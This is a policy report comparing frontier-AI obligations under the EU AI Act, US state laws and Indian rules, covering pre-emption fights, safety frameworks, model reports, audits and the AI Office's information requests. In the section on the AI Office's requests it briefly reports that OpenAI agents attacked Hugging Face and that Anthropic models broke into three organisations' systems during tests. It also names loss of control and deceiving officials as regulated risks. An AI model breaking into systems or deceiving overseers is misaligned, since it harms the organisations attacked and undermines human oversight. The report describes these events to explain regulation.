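# Overlapping AI obligations for frontier labs and cloud providers in the EU, India and the United States

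## Which rules apply to AI developers and cloud providers in the EU, India and the United States

Companies that train advanced AI models, and the cloud providers whose data centres run them, sell to customers in most of the world. Each government regulates the part of this business that involves its own market or territory, so a model can fall under several bodies of law as soon as it is released.

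The EU has one AI statute, the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. The United States has no general federal statute on AI, but three states regulate the developers of the largest models. The federal government has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws. India has no AI statute and applies its general internet law while a ministry prepares a dedicated AI law.

### The European Union: one statute, in stages

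The 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and the models underlying them according to their capabilities. AI systems are finished products, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Act bans a few uses of these systems, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses and requires little more than disclosure for most others. The leading labs fall under the rules for general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

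Every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one accepted way to meet these duties.

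The Act's parts apply on different dates, and the EU has moved several of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models that reach the market from this day on |
| 2 August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on sale before August 2026; new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material |
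| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk systems, for example in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety law covers |

The last two dates come from the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised clients that the Omnibus delay does not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. The grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027, does little for the leading labs because they have mostly moved on to newer ones.

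The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against model providers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documentation, training-data summaries and other compliance documents. If those are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, through an API or the source code. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to comply or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and can be fined solely for refusing to provide documents or access.

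Before it evaluates a model or orders changes, the Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office has also described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and expects to hold more of them now that it can fall back on formal powers.

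It is difficult to predict how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules. Christoph considered its handling of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the nearest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months under that law but fined nobody in the first year. However, the team responsible was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office unit for systemic-risk models is small, and a report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Requesting documents requires far fewer resources than testing a frontier model hands-on, so early enforcement will probably rely mostly on document requests.

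As well as models, the Office supervises AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. National authorities supervise most other systems. A lab that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore deals with the Office for both the model and the chatbot, while a bank that builds a chatbot on the same model deals with its national authority.

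### The United States: state laws and the fight to displace them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and generally require them to publish safety documents and report dangerous incidents. Many other states have passed AI laws on narrower or different subjects, such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination.

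Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). Supporters of a single national standard first tried to get it from Congress, through a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides them. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law, however, and The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) says companies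 must keep complying with state laws until a court rules otherwise.

The campaign has still had effects, mostly through pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier developers, and the bill did not pass. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither lawsuit concerned the frontier-developer laws.

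The FTC voted in July to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power. In the autumn the Justice Department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The new body deals mainly with the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, judging by the memorandum described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also coordinates the department's civil suits over AI, so cases against states could continue as one of its many tasks.

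Congress has returned to the question of whether to block state AI laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It paired federal safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority to regulate AI from deployment onwards.

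*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written. Bullock would have accepted a bar that removed only the three frontier laws and replaced them with equivalent federal ones. But no earlier pre-emption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can say with confidence how broadly courts would read it. Trahan's own office expected the draft to reach further than the frontier laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office named a California law on training-data summaries and parts of another on watermarks.

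The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier-safety part became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It narrowed the pre-emption to transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could not have added new duties on those subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets.

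In November Trahan proposed that the federal law override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the change and that Trahan may go ahead alone. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which favours the proposal, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the three frontier laws, so the companies they cover have to follow them.

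Supporters of one federal standard make both commercial and institutional arguments. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most and may drive some services out of some states. The association estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from pre-empting state rules, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department can write detailed technical rules and license auditors, while the state government of Illinois cannot realistically do the same for software companies based in California.

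Opponents reply that Congress has little to replace the state laws it would remove. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored the Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to write federal rules and leave state authority intact. The complaint about a patchwork seems weaker for frontier developers than for the rest of the industry. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three frontier laws as substantially identical, and Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiating the Illinois law. The larger differences are among the many other state laws, most of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

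### India: general internet law, with an AI statute on the way

India governs AI mainly through the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules under it. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes most of those rules. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, handles cybersecurity incidents. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers personal data, and regulators such as the central bank set further requirements for the industries they oversee.

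In November 2025 the Indian government issued non-binding AI Governance Guidelines. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". The committee behind the guidelines judged that existing law could deal with many AI risks. It recommended voluntary measures, plus amendments to settle open questions such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It acknowledged that voluntary frameworks cannot be enforced and that Indian law does not make clear how responsibility is divided between developers, deployers and users. Its action plan included new legislation only as a long-term item.

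On 8 October 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. The paper was still not out on 6 December. An official said in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* that new developments kept making the draft out of date, most recently the news about advanced models and encryption. The official also said that the framework would set broad principles and leave detailed rules to sector regulators. The telecom regulator has already started on its own rules, with draft guidelines in October proposing that operators be responsible for failures of the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors.

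Unnamed officials are the only source for what India's planned law will require of frontier developers. In NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, they described a possible vetting stage before release, with tests in a closed environment, and said the government had not yet decided what counts as a frontier model. The US government used executive powers to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the officials said they wanted a statute because Indian ministers could not do the same without one.

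NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported a possible 60-day consultation and a bill in the Budget Session of parliament, which usually runs from late January into April. No paper had appeared by 6 December, so a 60-day consultation would end in February at the earliest. That timetable is still possible but leaves no room for delay.

### One company, several legal roles

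The EU, India and the United States each attach legal duties to specific roles rather than to AI companies as such, and a large technology company usually has several roles. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models, sells access to them through a chatbot, rents computing power to other firms through Google Cloud and runs YouTube.

In the EU, Google is the provider of a general-purpose model because it developed Gemini and put it on the market under its own name. It is also the provider of the Gemini chatbot, which is an AI system. When Google Cloud runs another developer's model under that developer's name, the other developer remains the provider and must meet the obligations for that model. US frontier laws similarly apply to whoever trained the model. They do not cover a company that only hosts models, but other laws restrict where it keeps data and whom it may serve.

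India's central legal category is the intermediary, a service that stores or transmits information on behalf of others. The Information Technology Act lists web hosts and search engines as examples, so Google Cloud and YouTube clearly qualify. An intermediary has safe harbour under section 79 of the Act, meaning it is not liable for what its users do as long as it meets certain duties of care.

A chatbot fits this scheme badly because it handles the user's words, as a host does, but also writes the answer. A member of parliament asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether it planned guidelines to separate services that give access to other people's content from services that generate their own. The government replied in writing on 29 July 2026 that the status of any service depends on its nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

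The answer is defensible, because the same chatbot may fetch a web page in one reply and compose a poem in the next, but it leaves developers uncertain until a court or a new law settles the matter. Until then, it is prudent to follow the intermediary rules, including the 2026 ones on AI-generated content, because a company can argue for safe harbour only if it follows them. The government is reconsidering the point as part of the planned law, according to Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools*.

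### How each system reaches foreign companies

Most of these developers are American, so the EU and India are largely regulating foreign companies. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and providers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. The AI Office's strongest sanction is to bar a model from the EU market, but it cannot stop the model's use elsewhere.

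India's Information Technology Act applies to violations committed abroad if they involve a computer in India, so it covers most services with Indian users. The officials who spoke to NDTV about the coming law said that a company operating in India will have to follow Indian law.

In the United States, whether the rules apply depends on what a company has done. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model above the threshold, and the definition doesn't mention where the company has its headquarters. The FRONTIER Act would cover any such developer that operates "in interstate or foreign commerce". But a state's ability to enforce its law is weaker than the wording suggests. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise even Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could, and supervising a developer in China with no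 American office would be harder still.

### Duplication, divergence and conflict

When several laws apply to one company they can overlap in three ways, and the difference matters because the remedies are so unlike.

Duplication means two laws require the same thing. The transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois are the clearest example. A developer whose safety document satisfies one of them has done nearly all the work needed to satisfy the others.

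Laws diverge when they require different things but a company can comply with all of them. For example, Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance with its safeguards, starting in 2028 (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). A company would have to pay for the audit, but commissioning it would not break any rule in California.

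Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. Schruers's example is online age checks, which some laws require while others restrict collecting or storing the personal data needed for them. If the second law forbids only storing the data, the service can check a document and delete it immediately, so the laws diverge but do not conflict. If it forbids collecting the data, the service cannot lawfully offer the same product in both places. Companies have an interest in describing divergence as conflict, because conflict is a stronger argument for pre-emption, so each such claim needs checking against the text of both laws.

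### Training, release, hosting and incidents

Whether a company can give a local answer to a local rule depends largely on what the rule attaches to.

Developers normally train a large model once for all countries, so one country's rule about what goes into the model affects customers everywhere. The EU's AI Act can have this effect even though its copyright and training-content duties begin only when the model reaches the EU market. Training is over by then, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe later has to plan for those duties from the start.

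The June draft in Congress turned this distinction into a legal boundary. It defined "development" as what a developer does before deployment, including setting the training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model passes its safety thresholds. States would have lost the power to regulate that stage, where one state's rule changes the product for everyone, but could still have regulated from deployment onwards, where a rule can stay local. The boundary is not always clear, because a watermark appears in a model's output after release but the developer may have to build it in beforehand. This may be why the draft would have displaced only parts of California's watermark law.

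A developer can release a model at different times in different countries, such as March in the United States and June in the EU, or leave a feature out in one place. The pre-launch tests under discussion in India would apply at release, so a company that found them too slow could withhold the model from India without changing it for anyone else. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model's development or internal use, as well as its deployment, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike a country's release rules, an order to stop development would affect every market at once.

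Hosting duties depend on where the servers and customers are, and a cloud provider with data centres in many countries can often meet them country by country by choosing where to keep the data and run the model. A company can also choose where to launch a model, but it cannot choose where an incident will have its effects. If somebody steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), the company may have to report the theft to authorities in several countries, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline.

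## Safety frameworks, model reports and audits

The EU and the three US states require frontier developers to write two main safety documents. A safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A model report covers what the company tested in a single model, what it found and why it released it. The laws differ on which companies they cover, who may read the documents and who checks them.

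The AI Act states the EU duties in a few lines. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice turns them into documents with set contents and deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the chapter's full text. A company that declines to sign the Code must show the Commission by other means that it meets the Act.

As the three state laws are nearly identical, the table gives New York's and Illinois's rules mainly by how they differ from California's.

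| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Above 10^26 FLOP | As California | As California |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Over $500 million a year | As California | As California |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes | As California | As California |
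| Framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 |
| Report at release | Full report to the AI Office | Public report with risk summaries | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used outsiders | As California | As California |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
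| Publication | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and report, with redactions | As California | As California, plus the redacted audit report |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As New York |
| Start | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

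### Two models on either side of the American threshold

A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP is at three times the EU's threshold but under a third of the threshold in the three American state laws. A company that sells it in Europe therefore has duties for the model under EU law but not under the state laws. The states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so more than 7×10^25 FLOP of further training after release would bring the model under their laws.

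The AI Office can exempt a model above the EU's threshold or include one below it, according to a comparison of the four regimes by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In 2025 they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

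The Code already sets lighter requirements for models behind the frontier. A lab that has put its flagship model through the full EU process can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary for a smaller model that qualifies as a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, the smaller model must score no higher than the flagship on the relevant benchmarks, and the lab must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A start-up would struggle to use this route because it would need detailed knowledge of the model it compares its own with, which rivals rarely share.

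A model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP is above both thresholds, so all four regimes can apply. The states reserve most duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small lab can therefore count as large because of its affiliates' revenue.

An independent start-up below that threshold must still publish a report with basic product information when it releases the model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company, but need not mention catastrophic risk. The start-up must also report dangerous incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one would not be fined under it for skipping the report.

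The EU has no revenue test, so the same start-up would have to give the AI Office a framework and a full model report, although the Code lets small and mid-sized companies provide less detail. A young company with a very large model may therefore have to explain its risk assessment in full to the AI Office without having to disclose any of it to the American public.

The New York and Illinois laws also cover only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California's law has no such limit and that New York exempts universities' academic research. These differences rarely matter for a model on general sale across the United States.

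### Before release

Suppose a large developer tells the Commission on 1 March 2027 that it is training the 2×10^26 FLOP model and plans to launch it worldwide on 1 June. Under the Code, it must finish its safety framework within four weeks of that notice, by 29 March, and at least two weeks before launch. A 1 April launch would therefore move the deadline up to 18 March. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that already has a framework only needs to update it.

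The framework has to divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. In it, the company lists the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The company also sets criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back.

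The company sets the criteria itself, which leaves it a lot of discretion. But the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

California and New York require a company to describe its method but set no comparable test for release. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and New York how it "handles" them. METR reads New York's law as demanding a more detailed framework. Gluck compared the two laws clause by clause, found the same list in both and thought the different verb might at most mean slightly more attention to day-to-day practice. Gluck's reading seems better supported, so one document should satisfy both states.

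From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois that names their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. They must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and operating without a current one can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. California has no equivalent requirement.

### Published promises become enforceable

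State law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, including any commitments it made voluntarily. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

California does not say how strict the promise must be. Its legislature said it aimed to increase transparency and acknowledged that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). A broken promise to delay a release whenever a certain test fails is much easier to identify than a broken promise to "consider" the result. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because specific ones can expose them to more liability.

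A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a commitment. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A signatory of the EU Code must also follow its own framework, but the Code sets minimum contents for that framework. The AI Office can object that the framework is inadequate even if the company has followed it fully.

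### The risks each law covers

All four regimes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. The EU also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, a category the state laws don't have. It means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Examples would be a persuasion campaign that adapts to each voter, or a model that deceives officials over a long series of conversations.

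All four cover cyberattacks but define them differently. The EU covers any model that makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier, including for a human hacker using it as a tool. The states cover cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a model that helps a criminal gang write and aim its malware is an EU cyber risk but falls outside that part of the state definition. Companies typically test for both, so the difference affects what they have to publish more than what they measure.

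The states also treat a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They exclude harm from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. The EU sets no casualty figure. Signatories must assess the four named risks and also look for others, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes.

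A company that writes one risk assessment for all markets will normally start from the EU's list, because an assessment based only on the American list would not cover everything the EU requires.

### On launch day

The company in the example must produce two reports by 1 June. The one for the AI Office is far more detailed. In it, the company explains how it built the model, how it wants the model to behave, why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. For each relevant test, it describes the method and results and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the Office can judge the scores for itself. The report also covers the company's development plans for the next six months.

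Companies may redact this report only where national security law requires them to. They send it through EU SEND, a secure platform run by the European Commission, and the Office must treat it as confidential. Signatories publish a shorter version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

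The states instead require a large developer to publish its report on its website before or on launch day, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all of this in the "system card" or "model card" that most labs already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows for California.

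The two duties differ but do not conflict. The EU's confidentiality rules limit what the Office may do with a report, but the Code does not stop a company from publishing its own findings. A lab can write the long EU report first and draw the American one from it. A later section covers what this means for outsiders who want to compare models.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report on launch day and the full report up to 15 business days later (22 June in the example). The states don't allow such a delay, so the public report can come out before the AI Office receives the full one.

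After launch, the Code requires a new version of the report whenever something seriously undermines the company's reasons for considering the model safe enough. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months (by 1 December in this case), unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The states require a new report only when the company substantially modifies the model.

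The EU requires a model report only when a model reaches the market, so a lab doesn't have to submit one while it keeps the model for its own use. But California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary every three months of any catastrophic risk they have assessed from internal use. New York and Illinois have similar rules, and these summaries are confidential.

### Testing the model and auditing the company

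An outside evaluator tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures. The EU Code requires evaluation and Illinois requires an audit, so a company that meets one requirement has not thereby met the other.

Under the Code, independent evaluators must test a new frontier model unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the example, the evaluators would have to start by early May.

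The Code also requires companies to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

California and New York only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a model. A company that used none could simply report that.

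Illinois requires each large developer to hire an auditor for a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises, take no copies or notes and keep the material confidential.

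The audit report says whether the company substantially complied, explains any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor checks that the company wrote a framework, published it and followed it, which is why METR calls this a procedural audit. The law does not direct the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, so a clean audit is little evidence of how dangerous the model is. A company could pass with weak thresholds if it applied them faithfully, or fail for missing a step even though its thresholds were demanding. The audit is still useful because until now outsiders have mostly had to trust labs' claims that they follow their own policies.

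The auditor's independence is also limited. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins' advice to clients, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), identifies the more immediate problem that few organisations may be qualified by 2028. Traditional audit firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

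The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state's emergency agency finds it equivalent. The federal document would have to require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's, as well as independent audits. No current federal statute on frontier AI contains both requirements.

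### The White House Accord and India's audit guidelines

The nearest federal counterpart, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

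Companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards for the controls those auditors would presumably examine. The first contracts will therefore have to be flexible, or the companies will have to revise them in February.

The Accord may help labs prepare for the Illinois audit, since an auditor hired this winter could develop the necessary expertise before 2028. It probably cannot replace that audit. Under the state's test, a substitute must be a federal document that requires independent audits, but the Accord is voluntary and a company can leave it without breaking any law. A later regulation or guidance document based on the Accord might qualify.

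India has taken a narrower approach through cybersecurity. In November 2026, CERT-In issued guidelines for AI audits that sort systems into four tiers of criticality. The guidelines bind only the auditors it has accredited, so a foreign lab has no new duty to publish a framework or commission an audit.

These requirements may still affect a model developer through its customers. When an accredited auditor examines an Indian bank's AI system, for example, the bank may need information about the underlying model that only the developer has. The developer could refuse its customer's request, but would risk losing the contract.

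### How the labs have responded

Most leading Western labs have signed the EU Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and many signatories are much smaller firms, so the chapter covers fewer companies than signed it.

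xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed nothing, so it has to do this for all its duties. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the same legal standard, but it loses the Code's ready-made way of proving compliance and has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. Meta did join the American Accord, which suggests that it objects more to the EU's terms than to outside scrutiny.

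A company can write one framework for both the EU and the United States. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, which is consistent with the European requirements being broader.

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments separate. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and similar rules. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remained in place as a voluntary commitment that can go beyond what the law requires.

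Because the duty to comply with a published framework applies only to the compliance document, the separation lets Anthropic set more ambitious or experimental goals in the other document without making each one a possible $1 million violation. That may preserve commitments that lawyers would otherwise remove. But the public has to read both documents to learn what the company intends to do, and the state can directly enforce only one of them.

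If a company told the public that it was following a voluntary policy when it was not, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply. A state would have to prove that the statement was materially misleading, which is harder than proving a breach of the framework.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

According to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The Office could not yet compel them to share it and had to rely on informal talks.

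The Office first used its formal powers on 24 August, three weeks after it received them, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, published on the weekend of 29 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

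The first of two sets of questions dealt with security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It followed a summer in which OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The second set dealt with copyright and went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

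Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures are more authoritative and roughly match the announced total. But Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received *additional* questions, so some companies may have received both sets.

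The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that a Commission spokesman also played them down as simple requests. The name is misleading because the Office requests information about general-purpose *models* under Article 91, and a company that ignores such a request risks a fine. When the Office investigates an AI *system*, such as a chatbot, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the Office. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

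The Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said testing the newest models takes a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance may matter as much as the questions, since companies now know more about what the Office will expect in their next model reports.

The Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not establish that any company broke the law. If the replies leave doubts about a model, the Office could evaluate it next, under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2026. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf.

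## Reporting one incident to several governments

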